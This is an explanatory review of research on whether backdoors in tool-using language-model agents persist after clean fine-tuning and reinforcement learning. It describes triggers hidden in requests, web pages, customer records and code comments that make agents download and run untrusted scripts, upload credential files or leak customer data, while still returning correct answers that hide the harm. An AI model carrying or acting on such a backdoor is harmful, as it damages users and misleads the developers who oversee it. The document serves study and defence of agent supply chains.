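# Persistence of backdoors in tool-using language-model agents after clean fine-tuning

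## Backdoored agents and what clean fine-tuning is expected to do

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that someone has trained into a machine-learning model. The model works normally on ordinary inputs but produces an output the attacker chose when a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears. Researchers first studied backdoors in image classifiers, where the damage was a wrong label, and later in language models, where it was false or abusive text. A backdoor can do more damage in an agent, which is a language model that issues commands and tool calls. A program executes these and returns the results to the model as its next input, so a backdoored agent can delete files, leak passwords or spend money.

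Many agent developers start from a model released by another organisation and train it further on data they trust. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison et al., 2024) tested whether safety training removes a backdoor from a model. Newer studies have tested whether further training on trusted data removes one from an agent, and their results conflict.

### One run in a shell, with and without a backdoor

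Suppose a user asks an agent with access to a Linux shell how many files are in /etc. The model generates a command that lists the directory. The scaffold, the ordinary software around the model, runs the command and adds the output to the model's context. The model then generates a second command that counts the lines of the listing, the shell returns 220, and the model gives 220 as its answer.

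*BadAgent* (Wang, Xue et al., 2024) uses this run to illustrate a backdoor. When two filler words are added to the end of the request, the backdoored model's first command downloads a script from an untrusted server and executes it. The model then lists the directory, counts the files and answers 220 as before, so a user who reads only the answer has no reason to suspect anything. The filler words are the trigger, and the download is the target action, the harmful command or tool call that the attacker wants the trigger to produce.

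The record of a run, with its observations and actions in order, is a trajectory. Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, write the loop that generates it as two alternating operations. Let q be the user's request and aᵢ the model's thought and action at step i. The model draws aᵢ from a probability distribution that depends on everything so far,

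aᵢ ~ π( · | q, a₁, o₁, …, aᵢ₋₁, oᵢ₋₁),

and the environment returns an observation, oᵢ = O(aᵢ). A chatbot with a backdoor has one place for the trigger and one for the harm, the prompt and the reply. In the loop, the trigger can enter through q or through any observation, and the harm can occur at any step after that.

The basic measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases with the trigger in which the agent performs the target action. The false trigger rate is the same share for cases without the trigger. An attacker wants an ASR near 100% and a false trigger rate near zero, since a backdoor that fires at random is soon noticed. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) estimate both rates from 100 partial trajectories, each tested with and without the trigger. The model generates one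 continuation of each version, and they check whether it contains the target command. With samples of that size, a single case changes the result by one percentage point, and a measured false trigger rate of zero is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

Zhan and colleagues measure task success as the share of 300 software problems that the agent resolves, whereas Wang and colleagues count correct individual steps, excluding the attacker's steps. The two figures are not interchangeable, because an agent can take most steps correctly and still fail the task.

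### Where the trigger sits

In the shell example, the trigger is part of the user's request. Yang and colleagues call this a query attack. In what they call an observation attack, the trigger appears in something the environment returns. They illustrate both with a shopping agent. In the query attack, a request for sneakers makes the agent add "Adidas" to its first search and ignore every other brand. In the observation attack, the agent searches normally, but if an Adidas product appears in the results, the agent chooses it without weighing the alternatives. Only a query attack can corrupt the first action, because the agent has to act once before it observes anything.

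The trigger's placement determines who can activate the backdoor. If the trigger is in the request, an attacker with access to the deployed agent may type it or, if it is an everyday phrase, a customer may type it unknowingly. Yang and colleagues argue that accidental activation by customers spreads the harm from the company that deploys the model to the public.

An attacker who uses a trigger in the environment does not have to address the agent directly. Agents read web pages, product listings and source files written by strangers, so anyone who can write to one of those places can leave the trigger there. Wang and colleagues hid theirs in a web page's button and in a shop's listing, and Zhan and colleagues put theirs in a code comment. The attacker does not need an account on the system where the agent runs, and the user's request can be innocent.

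This resembles prompt injection, a better-known attack that hides instructions in material an agent will read. An injected prompt has to describe the harmful act, but a trigger doesn't have to describe anything, because the model's weights link it to the harmful command. The comment that Zhan and colleagues used looks like a leftover test label, and a filter that searches for suspicious instructions would find none in it.

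A backdoored agent can still produce the correct final output. Yang and colleagues include a variant in which only the steps the agent takes change. For example, an agent might send every translation through one particular tool and still return a correct translation. The shell run also leaves the final output correct. A tester who checked only the agent's answers would miss the backdoor in both cases.

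### One party's weights, another party's training

Composer 2, the coding model of the software company Cursor, is a real example of the division of labour that makes inherited backdoors possible, in which one company trains a base model and another turns it into an agent. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company compared candidate base models on coding knowledge, ability to track state and speed in use. It chose Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with 1.04 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor then trained the model further on mostly code, followed by a short phase of supervised fine-tuning and large-scale reinforcement learning in environments that imitate real sessions. The resulting agent can edit files, run shell commands and search the web.

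Nothing suggests that Kimi K2.5 contains a backdoor, but the case shows that such adaptation is ordinary and that a product's users may not know where its weights came from. Cursor launched Composer 2 without naming its base model, which became known only after Kimi employees examined Composer 2, as The Decoder reported in *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). Moonshot called the arrangement an authorised commercial partnership in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026). Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, started from the same Kimi checkpoint, according to The Indian Express in *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). Whatever a base model contains can therefore pass into several products.

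Zhan and colleagues base their threat model on this kind of arrangement. Their attacker supplies the weights, knows what kind of work the developer intends the agent to do and which scaffold it will use, and can leave a trigger where the agent may read it. The attacker does not see the developer's training data and has no part in the training. The developer controls everything after delivery but does not know that a backdoor exists or what its trigger looks like.

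*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), lists several ways to plant a backdoor: weight tampering, poisoned training data, small add-on weight files that users download and merge into their models, and uploads through commercial fine-tuning services. It includes survival through later fine-tuning among the aims an attacker may have, along with stealth and a high success rate.

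### How developers retrain a model

Supervised fine-tuning teaches by imitation. The developer collects trajectories in which an agent did the task well and adjusts the weights so that the model assigns a higher probability to the actions in them. For agents the calculation usually leaves out the observations. Zhan and colleagues minimise

L = −E Σ log π(cₜ | c₁, …, cₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs only over the tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) that the agent itself produced. Shell output and file contents serve as context, and the model does not learn to predict them. When the trajectories come from a trustworthy source and the developer knows nothing of trigger or target action, this is clean fine-tuning.

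Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves an original weight matrix W unchanged and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, which the model adds to W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has nearly 17 million entries, while a rank-8 correction needs only about 65,000 numbers. QLoRA does the same but stores the base model in compressed, 4-bit form. The two thin matrices form an adapter, which a developer can keep as a separate file or merge into W after training.

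In reinforcement learning on task reward, the agent learns from its own scored attempts instead of copying correct actions. It attempts a task several times, a program scores each attempt by its result, and the update makes the actions of the better attempts more probable and those of the worse attempts less probable. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, an attempt that resolves the software problem receives a reward of 1, an unsuccessful code change receives partial credit for its similarity to the correct one, and an attempt that changes no code receives nothing. Cursor also samples several attempts per task, updates all the weights, and adds rewards for coding style and communication.

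The amount of training varies widely. The Indian Express quotes a Cursor executive as saying that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 went into the base model, and the rest into Cursor's own training. Zhan and colleagues train models of up to 30 billion parameters for 3,000 supervised updates and 150 steps of reinforcement learning. Results at that scale apply most directly to developers who adapt a model lightly, and are weaker evidence about a company that trains as heavily as Cursor did.

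### Why clean training might remove a backdoor, and why it might not

The hope that clean fine-tuning will remove a backdoor rests on forgetting. A neural network stores all its learned behaviour in one shared set of weights. Training on new data changes those weights to fit the new data, and unless the developer takes special measures, nothing preserves older behaviour that the new examples don't exercise. Researchers call the extreme form of this catastrophic forgetting. A backdoor should be a good candidate for it, since the clean data contains no examples of the target action.

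There is some evidence that fine-tuning can weaken behaviour that its data doesn't exercise. Li and colleagues found that purely benign fine-tuning samples can compromise a model's safety alignment, including its trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, even though the samples contain no examples of complying with such requests. Clean fine-tuning might also weaken a backdoor by accident.

The training objective gives a reason to expect the opposite, that the backdoor will survive. Two models that behave identically on every input without the trigger have the same loss on clean data, even if one of them runs a malicious script when the trigger appears. Supervised fine-tuning on that data has no basis for favoring the harmless model, because none of the examples shows the trigger followed by a correct action. An attacker can also train the model in advance to keep the two situations apart.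 Zhan and colleagues do this with paired examples, in which the same context appears once with the trigger and the target action, and once without the trigger and with the normal response. Much of the developer's later training on ordinary inputs then repeats what the model already learned from the attacker's trigger-free examples.

Reinforcement learning is no more likely to remove the backdoor. If the trigger never occurs in the training tasks, the agent will almost never perform the target action, so the reward will have almost no chance to penalise it. Even if the trigger did occur by chance, training might not correct the behaviour. If the reward scored only the finished code, an agent that leaked a password file and then fixed the bug would still receive the full reward.

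Neither argument settles whether a backdoor will survive clean fine-tuning. A backdoor can survive because clean data contains no direct correction, but its survival isn't guaranteed. Triggered and ordinary inputs pass through the same weights, so an update that makes normal commands more probable in one context may make them more probable in the other. The argument from forgetting shows that nothing protects the backdoor, but not that clean updates weaken it. Adapters add further doubt because they leave the weights that produced the backdoor unchanged, although the adapter's correction may still outweigh them. How far a given backdoor relies on the same mechanisms as ordinary tool use is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between models.

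### Persistence through training and persistence within a run

The word "persistence" has two meanings in this literature. In this report, it means that a backdoor survives later training. *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a trigger that survives the steps of a single run. An agent writes its plans, retrieved documents and tool outputs back into its context, so a trigger that enters at one step is still present at the next and can influence everything that follows.

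Feng and colleagues planted triggers in the planning, memory and tool stages of several agents. For agents that run on GPT models, they report trigger persistence of 43.58% for planning attacks, 77.97% for memory attacks and 60.28% for tool attacks. Their paper also gives these numbers as average attack success rates, so they measure how often an attack reached its goal, not how many steps a trigger lasted. They don't measure persistence through retraining either, because the attacks on GPT models altered what passed through the agent's loop without changing the model's weights.

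Feng and colleagues classify the persistence of the BadAgent attack as "short-term", while Wang and colleagues, who devised it, describe it as extremely robust to fine-tuning on trustworthy data. Both can be right, because a backdoor may act only once, early in a run, and still be present after months of further training.

Studies differ on how well backdoors survive clean fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues found that it left their backdoors almost intact. Zhan and colleagues found that it cut attack success from 100% to 20% or less, and that subsequent reinforcement learning did not eliminate what remained. A proposed removal method, the defensive backdoor, has a defender plant a known backdoor in a suspect model and then train it away, in the hope that this also removes the unknown one.

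## The case that clean fine-tuning leaves the backdoor in place

Wang and colleagues built BadAgent to show that an attacker could make an agent misuse its tools. They then trained the compromised models further on clean trajectories, a common defence against backdoors in other kinds of model, and were surprised by how well the backdoors survived. The average attack success rate changed by less than two percentage points, and in one set-up the rate rose.

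The attacker in the study publishes model weights for others to use. Some victims run the weights as they are, while others fine-tune them first. The retraining test covers the victims who fine-tune.

### How Wang and colleagues planted the backdoors

Wang and colleagues worked with three open-weight models. They fine-tuned ChatGLM3-6B, a general-purpose model with about 6 billion parameters, for agent work themselves. The other two, AgentLM-7B and AgentLM-13B, are versions of Meta's Llama 2 that Zeng, Liu and colleagues had already trained as agents (*AgentTuning*, 2023).

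The trajectories came from AgentInstruct, a dataset that Zeng and colleagues built for the same project. It covers six kinds of task: chores in a simulated household, web shopping, web navigation, questions over a knowledge graph, work in a Linux shell, and database queries. Zeng and colleagues filtered the trajectories for correctness. For database tasks, for example, they discarded those in which GPT-4's result differed from that of a reference query. Wang and colleagues used the shell, shopping and web-navigation tasks.

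Wang and colleagues gave each task one trigger and one target action. The shell backdoor is the one from the /etc example. In the shopping task, the trigger is a fake product in the search results. The agent clicks on it, buys it and drops the original request. In their printed example, the user wants a Bluetooth earpiece for under $130 and the fake product costs $10,000. In the web-navigation task, the trigger is a button in the page's code that human visitors cannot see. The agent clicks the button, the page does not change, and the agent clicks again, so even a button with no function can trap it in a loop.

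In the shell and web-navigation examples, the agent writes that it has detected the trigger just before it takes the harmful action, because Wang and colleagues put that sentence into the poisoned training data. Anyone who read the full log of a triggered run would see it.

Wang and colleagues planted the backdoors with QLoRA and a related method, AdaLoRA, which makes larger corrections to the weight matrices that matter more for the task. With both, they changed only matrices in the attention layers, the parts of the network that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. Training on one consumer graphics card took two to five hours for the 6B and 7B models and six to eight hours for the 13B model.

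Across the 18 combinations of model, task and method, attack success ranged from 85% to 100%, and the false trigger rate was always zero. The backdoors had little effect on ordinary work. On shell tasks without the trigger, the original models took 66.8% to 70.9% of steps correctly, and the backdoored models took 61.2% to 71.5% correctly. The trigger sometimes made the rest of the run less accurate. ChatGLM3 with an AdaLoRA backdoor took 61.2% of its shell steps correctly without the trigger but only 36.6% with it, so a user might notice poor work even without seeing the download.

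How much poisoned data went into these models is unclear. Wang and colleagues write that they poisoned half of the training data. They also trained ChatGLM3 with 20%, 60% and 100% shares of poisoned data, and the scores for the 100% share are identical to the ChatGLM3 scores in their main results. Either one of the labels is wrong or "half" refers to something else, such as the half of the dataset they later set aside for planting the backdoor.

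The share can affect how strong the backdoor is. With AdaLoRA, attack success on the shell task was 85% at the highest share, 70% at the middle one and 35% at the lowest. With QLoRA, it was 100% at all three. Wang and colleagues used only QLoRA in the retraining test, and every model had an attack success rate above 90% before retraining. They therefore tested clean training only on strong backdoors, and one that worked a third of the time might have faded.

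### Retraining on clean trajectories

For the retraining test, Wang and colleagues split the data for each task, using 50% to plant the backdoor, 30% for clean training, 10% for tests with the trigger, and 10% for tests without it. No trajectory appeared in both training sets.

They also varied which layers the clean training changed. An attacker who uses adapters alters only a few of the model's matrices. A defender who trains the same matrices might overwrite the alteration, but one who trains others leaves it in place and can only counteract it. A real defender would not know which matrices were altered, so Wang and colleagues tested both cases. The table gives their averages over the three models, in percent.

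| Task | Layers in clean training | Attack success before | Attack success after | Correct steps without trigger, before | Correct steps without trigger, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | Same as attack | 98.3 | 100.0 | 64.7 | 68.1 |
| Shell | Others | 98.3 | 96.7 | 65.4 | 65.4 |
| Shopping | Same as attack | 94.5 | 94.4 | 95.6 | 96.2 |
| Shopping | Others | 95.4 | 94.4 | 91.8 | 92.1 |

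None of the individual results behind the averages fell by much. Across the 12 combinations of model, task and layers, attack success was unchanged in seven, rose in two and fell in three. The largest fall was 5.6 percentage points, to 94.4%, for ChatGLM3 on the shopping task. The lowest final score was 90%, for AgentLM-13B on the shell task, so Wang and colleagues' summary of "above 90%" is very slightly too strong. The small rises and falls are probably noise, since there were so few test cases and differences of this size also appeared before any clean training. ChatGLM3's shell backdoor, for example, scored 95% in one set-up and 100% in the other.

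The choice of layers made almost no difference, so the backdoor probably did not survive only because the defender trained the wrong part of the network. A more likely explanation is that clean data does not directly correct the backdoor, since this is true whichever matrices the defender trains.

Wang and colleagues left web navigation out of the retraining test and give no reason. The omission matters less than it might because the test still covered both trigger placements, with the shell trigger in the user's request and the shopping trigger in the environment. But the test doesn't show whether the hidden button used in web navigation would have kept its effect after retraining.

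### How much clean training the models received

AgentInstruct is a small dataset. *A Survey on the Optimization of Large Language Model-based Agents* (2025) lists 1,866 filtered trajectories across the dataset's six tasks. That is an average of 311 per task, and 30% of 311 is about 93.

The scores allow a closer estimate of how much training data each side had. In the retraining test, attack success moves in steps of 5 points on the shell task and about 2.8 points on the shopping task, as it would with test sets of 20 and 36 cases. If those sets are the 10% shares, the developer had roughly 60 clean shell trajectories and 108 clean shopping trajectories to train on, fewer than the attacker, who had about 100 and 180.

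Wang and colleagues do not give the learning rate, the number of passes through the data or the number of updates for the clean fine-tuning. The share of correct steps rose by 3.4 points in one set-up and by less than one point in the other three, which indirectly suggests that the clean fine-tuning hardly changed the models.

The backdoor may have survived in at least two of the models because the clean data was not new to them. Zeng and colleagues built AgentInstruct to train agents such as AgentLM, so AgentLM had probably been trained on these clean trajectories before Wang and colleagues attacked it. A model that already assigns a high probability to the actions in its training data changes little when trained on them. BadAgent therefore does not show whether clean fine-tuning cannot remove the backdoor or whether this particular fine-tuning barely changed the model.

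The test is still realistic for some developers. A small firm that adapts a 7B model on one graphics card may well have only a hundred good trajectories, and it would be wrong to expect fine-tuning on so few to remove the backdoor. The test is weaker evidence about fine-tuning on thousands of trajectories.

The study by Wang and colleagues is also a weak guide to large models. They acknowledge that models above 13 billion parameters could behave differently. They defend the limit by saying that models up to this size were the most common in application development, because developers could work with them on a single consumer-level graphics card. Kimi K2.5, the base of Cursor's Composer 2, has about 80 times as many parameters as their largest model.

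### Three points of attack in *Malice in Agentland*

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested the same claim with newer models and more clean data, both by training adapters and by updating all the weights. They examined three points where an attacker could enter the process by which a company turns a language model into an agent.

An attacker who poses as a data supplier can plant a backdoor in the training data by including trajectories that pair a trigger with a harmful tool call. On customer-service tasks, only 100 poisoned trajectories alongside about 4,000 clean ones gave an attack success rate of 97.1%.

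An attacker can also poison the environment in which the developer collects data. Many developers have a large "teacher" model work through tasks and then train a smaller model on its trajectories. If a web page or tool output contains injected instructions and the teacher follows them, the harmful action enters the training set without the attacker editing it. The injected text then serves as the trigger. Before training on the teacher's trajectories, the smaller model followed the injected text 17% of the time in customer-service tasks and 41% in web tasks. After training, it did so 100% and 91.7% of the time.

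The third place is the base model itself, and here persistence is at stake, because the developer fine-tunes a backdoored model on clean data. Boisvert and colleagues describe the attacker's aim as a policy π that switches between two modes. If o is what the agent observes and t is the trigger, then

π(o) = π†(o) if o contains t,
π(o) = π\*(o) otherwise,

where π† performs the target action and π\* does the user's task properly. Clean training data only ever show the model cases covered by the lower line. Boisvert and colleagues' hypothesis is that the developer can therefore improve π\* as much as they like and still ship π† along with it.

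Boisvert and colleagues tested this on two benchmarks. In τ-bench, the agent plays a customer-service representative who looks up records and changes orders or bookings, while another model plays the customer. In WebArena, the agent operates websites through a browser, and they used 165 of its tasks. The target action was to send private information to a server the attacker controls. This information was the customer's details in τ-bench and the user's stated goal in WebArena. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent used the attacker's address.

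Both triggers are in the environment and look harmless. In τ-bench, the trigger is a boilerplate privacy notice attached to a customer record. In WebArena, it is a passage about website accessibility in a part of the page that the agent reads but the user does not see. In one τ-bench example, the agent looks up the customer, sends the customer's details elsewhere, changes the order as requested and politely offers further help.

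### Clean data from a new domain and from a familiar one

Boisvert and colleagues created their compromised base models by training with a poison rate of 50% for τ-bench and 25% for WebArena. After this training, Qwen-2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, leaked data in every triggered case on both benchmarks. The compromised model also looked like an improvement over the original, completing 39.1% of retail customer service tasks compared with 22.6%. A version they trained only on clean data completed 41.7%.

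For τ-bench, the clean stage simulates a developer adapting this retail agent to an airline. The airline section has only 50 tasks, of which Boisvert and colleagues used 25 for training and 25 for testing. They obtained 70 clean examples from the training tasks and added 930, 1,930 or 4,930 examples of general tool use from the public Glaive dataset. They updated all the weights over two passes through the data. Attack success stayed above 90%.

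Clean fine-tuning with adapters did not remove the backdoor either. Boisvert and colleagues trained rank-8 LoRA adapters on the compromised 7B model, using three passes over 500 or 1,000 clean examples. The attack still succeeded 100% of the time on the airline test tasks with either number of examples.

The WebArena test was more demanding. The developer fine-tuned on the same collection of about 45,000 observation-action pairs that the attacker had drawn on, but with every malicious example removed. Boisvert and colleagues consider this a strong defence because it trains correct behaviour to counter the backdoor in a setting the model already knows. Attack success remained at 100% after thousands of clean examples. Task success rose at first, so the training did affect ordinary work.

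The τ-bench result is less impressive than it looks from the number of examples. Two passes through 1,000 to 5,000 examples, in batches of 32, take only about 60 to 310 updates. Each update was also small, because Boisvert and colleagues set the learning rate, which scales the size of updates, to a tenth of what they had used to plant the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues ran 3,000 supervised updates and found that clean training did weaken a backdoor.

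All three versions of the data had 70 airline examples, and only the Glaive portion grew. The experiment therefore shows that a backdoor in customer-service work survives increasing amounts of general tool-use training, but it didn't test training on thousands of examples of an airline agent reading customer records, which is where the trigger appears.

The WebArena runs fill part of that gap, since all their clean data came from the relevant kind of work. Boisvert and colleagues also list learning rates for these runs that are 10 to 20 times the rate of the clean τ-bench stage, and they mention no lower rate for clean training. The WebArena result is therefore better evidence of persistence than anything in BadAgent or the τ-bench runs. It shares one weakness with BadAgent, because the model had already trained on the same source and may have had little left to learn from it.

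The target action is also much easier than the tasks the agent is given. The compromised Qwen model completed 17% of WebArena tasks but leaked the user's goal in every task when the trigger was present. A web task takes many correct steps in a row, while the leak takes a single tool call. Clean training could make an agent noticeably better or worse at its tasks and still leave it able to make that call.

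When Boisvert and colleagues tested the smaller, 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen on airline tasks directly after the poisoned retail training, the attack succeeded only 54.6% of the time, compared with 98.1% for the 7B model. Yet they report success rates above 90% on τ-bench after clean training, and the 3B model was among those they retrained. If both figures are right, clean training made the backdoor more effective in the 3B model. One possible reason is that an agent that has learned to handle airline requests reaches the record containing the trigger more often. Boisvert and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy, so the 7B results are safer to rely on.

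Boisvert and colleagues also planted backdoors in Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, where attack success was again about 99.7%. Larger size therefore did not protect these models from acquiring a backdoor. Whether size affects a backdoor's removal remains untested here, because they did not fine-tune the two larger models on clean data.

### Reinforcement learning on clean tasks

In a later version of the paper, Boisvert and colleagues added a test of reinforcement learning. They started from a 7B model backdoored at a 5% poison rate. The model already leaked data in 99.7% of triggered cases. They then used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task, to train it on 200 retail tasks that did not contain the trigger. The reward was 1 for a completed task and 0 for a failure.

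| Stage | Task success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 35.4% | 99.7% |
| After one pass | 44.6% | 99.7% |
| After two passes | 45.6% | 99.7% |
| After three passes | 45.3% | 99.6% |

Clean training raised the model's task performance by about ten percentage points, a large gain from a base of 35%, while attack success fell by only 0.1 percentage points. This result answers an objection that applies to BadAgent, where the backdoor may have survived because the clean stage hardly changed the model.

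Boisvert and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which depends only on completing the task and isn't reduced by a leak along the way. The experiment didn't test that explanation, because the agent had practically no occasion to leak anything without the trigger. It does show that improving an agent's ordinary behaviour by trial and error need not change behaviour that never occurs during the trials.

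Testing the argument about rewards would require including the trigger in the training tasks. The outcome would probably depend on the target action. Boisvert and colleagues also planted a backdoor that sends the agent to an attacker's website. It worked in 69% of triggered cases, and the agent completed only 5% of its tasks because visiting the wrong website takes it away from the user's request. If such a trigger appeared in training, rewarding completed tasks would discourage the target action. A leak that doesn't disrupt the task would escape that penalty, though Boisvert and colleagues suggest that rewards for individual steps might catch it.

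### The claim and its reach

Neither team claims that a backdoor is impossible to remove. Wang and colleagues do not know whether an effective defence exists, and they suggest exploring specialised detection methods or distillation, which trains a fresh model to imitate a suspect one. Boisvert and colleagues call for new fine-tuning methods that could provably neutralise an inherited backdoor. Their shared claim is about developers who take no special measures against backdoors and who assume that a model from a public repository will reflect the good data they train it on.

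One reason to expect the backdoor to survive is that clean data contains no examples of correct behaviour when the trigger is present. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't add them, and more clean data of the same kind only trains behaviour that was already correct. On this view, the experimental results are expected. Wang and colleagues saw no benefit from training the layers that held the backdoor, and Boisvert and colleagues saw none from training on a cleaned version of the attacker's data.

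One objection to the persistence view is that enough training on any data might eventually remove the backdoor. Proponents can accept this and still argue that developers will stop long before then, because they train only until the agent is good at its job. In the experiments in both papers, the agents got better at their jobs while the backdoor remained. The clean fine-tuning stages were short, however, so the experiments don't show how much more training it would take to remove the backdoor.

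Review papers have begun to repeat the general finding. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a systematization of attacks on agents, states that backdoors in pretrained models can persist through downstream adaptation, citing earlier work on model supply chains. This reflects how widely researchers accept the possibility, but it adds no new measurement for agents.

Boisvert and colleagues worry most that a surviving backdoor will mislead developers. A company that compares candidate models by task success will find that a backdoored model performs about as well as a clean one with the same training, and far better than the original base model. Further training raises the score again, so all the measures the company normally watches improve. The off-the-shelf guardrails the researchers tried did not reliably flag a problem either. Because many companies build on the same few base models, Boisvert and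 colleagues argue, one compromised release could reach thousands of products, even though each developer had trained on clean data and had evidence that the training worked.

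## The case that clean training weakens the backdoor without removing it

Zhan and colleagues found that clean fine-tuning can greatly weaken an agent's backdoor. In three coding models, 3,000 supervised updates on trustworthy trajectories cut attack success from 100% to between 7% and 20%. The reinforcement learning that followed barely reduced it further. A developer who trained this way would still release an agent with a backdoor that sometimes works.

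### Planting the backdoor and training over it

The agents in the study fix bugs in software repositories. They run in SWE-agent, a scaffold that lets a model read and edit files and run shell commands. Zhan and colleagues used three open-weight coding models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Two are versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The third, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token.

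The trigger is a short comment in source code, either in the task description or in something the agent reads while it works. The target action is a command that uploads a credentials file to the attacker's server. To plant the backdoor, Zhan and colleagues trained each model for 1,000 updates on 2,345 pairs of examples, with the comment at a randomly chosen line of code. Each of the three models then issued the upload command in all 100 triggered test cases.

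The researchers divided 9,094 trajectories from SWE-smith, a collection of software-engineering runs, by task to keep the attacker's data separate from the developer's. The attacker's pairs came from 2,304 tasks, and the developer's 5,000 trajectories, all successful, came from 3,295 others. The test cases came from a separate group of tasks. Tasks in different groups could still involve the same repository. This split removes a weakness of BadAgent and of Boisvert and colleagues' WebArena runs, where the models had probably already trained on the clean data or on something very similar.

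The developer's supervised stage was also substantial, and far heavier than the clean τ-bench stage of Boisvert and colleagues. With eight trajectories per update, 3,000 updates take the model through the 5,000 trajectories almost five times. Zhan and colleagues held the learning rate constant at the highest value the attacker had used.

### What supervised training left behind

The table gives attack success in percent. The trigger appears at a random point in the run in the main test and at the first possible point in the early-trigger test, when the agent has done little or nothing.

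| Model | Before clean training | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning | Early trigger, after supervised training | Early trigger, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 7B | 100 | 20 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| 30B | 100 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 12 |

Drops in attack success of 80 points or more are far too large to be chance, but the differences between the models are harder to interpret. With 100 test cases, a measured rate of 20% is compatible with a true rate from about 13% to 29%, and the rates for the 3B and 30B models are indistinguishable. Attack success also rose and fell during supervised training, so each figure depends partly on where the training stopped. These results give no evidence that model size affects how quickly a backdoor fades.

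The attack success rate that remains after clean training also depends on how the experiment is set up. After supervised training, the trigger comment almost never worked on the 7B model when it appeared early, but it worked in a fifth of cases when it appeared at a random point. On the 30B model, the position made hardly any difference at that stage. In an earlier version of the experiment, where the attacker's and developer's data partly overlapped, the remaining success rate was higher, at 40% for the 7B model and 49% for the 3B model.

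Zhan and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the agent issues a valid tool call with the right command, file and address. If the agent just writes about uploading the file, the attack has failed. They also check a single action in each test case, whereas Boisvert and colleagues count a leak at any point in a whole task. A remaining success rate of 20% on Zhan and colleagues' measure might therefore be higher on Boisvert and colleagues' measure. This does not undermine the fall, because Zhan and colleagues used the same measure before and after clean training.

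The link between trigger and command may remain even when an attack fails. In these tests, the model always produces its most probable output, so a failure shows only that another output was more probable than the upload command, whether by a wide or narrow margin. An agent that samples its outputs at random, as many deployed agents do, might still issue the command in some cases the tests count as safe.

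The two smaller agents got better at ordinary coding tasks while the backdoor faded. The 7B model resolved 4.3% of the 300 software problems before clean training and 6.7% after the supervised stage, and the 3B model rose from 2.7% to 6.7%. The 30B model, which had lost much of its skill when the backdoor was added, fell further, from 6.7% to 5.3%. Its backdoor faded about as much as the 3B model's did, so a backdoor can evidently fade without the agent improving at its job. But all three agents were poor by current standards, and the study has no example of a strong coding agent that stayed strong through clean training.

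### Why reinforcement learning left the rest alone

After supervised training, Zhan and colleagues ran 150 steps of GRPO, the method Boisvert and colleagues had also used, on 1,600 tasks from SWE-Gym, a training environment for software agents. The agent makes four attempts at each task. If attempt i earns the reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r₄)) / std(r₁, …, r₄),

where std is the standard deviation. The update makes the actions in an attempt more probable when Aᵢ is positive and less probable when it is negative. Suppose the rewards are 1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. Their mean is 0.4, so the actions of the first attempt gain probability, those of the second get no push either way, and those of the other two lose probability.

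This calculation can lower the probability of the upload command only if the agent issues the command during an attempt and that attempt earns less reward than its others. The clean tasks do not contain the trigger, so even a severe penalty for every leak would never be applied. The command's probability in a triggered context can still change as the weights change, but the reward does not push it downwards.

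A simpler reason to expect little change from this stage is that it involved much less training than the supervised stage. Its learning rate was a hundredth of the supervised rate, and it ran for 150 steps instead of 3,000. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of steps gives a rough idea of how far training can move the weights, and by that measure the supervised stage could move them at least 2,000 times as far. Zhan and colleagues also applied a small penalty for drifting from the model as it was at the start of the stage. A backdoor could survive such light training whatever the reward was.

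Boisvert and colleagues' agent clearly improved at its tasks, so their result is better evidence than Zhan and colleagues' that reinforcement learning leaves a backdoor intact. Zhan and colleagues' 7B agent solved only seven more of the 300 problems, rising from 6.7% to 9.0%. The 3B agent did not improve, and the 30B agent fell to 4.7%.

The most worrying figure in the table is the early-trigger result for the 30B model, where attack success rose from 6% to 12%. That is six more test cases, and Zhan and colleagues do not claim to know what caused the rise or whether it would recur. They note that Hubinger's team saw a slight increase in one configuration of its own safety-training work and considered both noise and improved capability as explanations. In the main test, none of the three models changed by more than one case. The results support the claim that this reinforcement learning did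 not remove the residual backdoor, but they only weakly support the idea that it strengthens one.

### Longer training on old and new trajectories

Three thousand supervised updates removed most of the backdoor, and Zhan and colleagues tested whether more would remove the rest. They used the 7B model, without the reinforcement learning stage, and first trained it for 3,100 more updates on the same 5,000 trajectories. This doubled the length of the training but reduced attack success only from 20% to 17%.

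They then continued training two copies of a model saved near the end of that run. They trained the first on the same trajectories for another 800 updates, and attack success stayed at 16%. They trained the second on 4,871 unseen trajectories from tasks outside all the earlier groups, and after 3,100 updates attack success was 2%.

| Continuation of the 7B model | Additional updates | Attack success before | Attack success after |
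|---|---|---|---|
| Same trajectories | 3,100 | 20% | 17% |
| Same trajectories, continued further | 800 | 17% | 16% |
| Unused trajectories | 3,100 | 17% | 2% |

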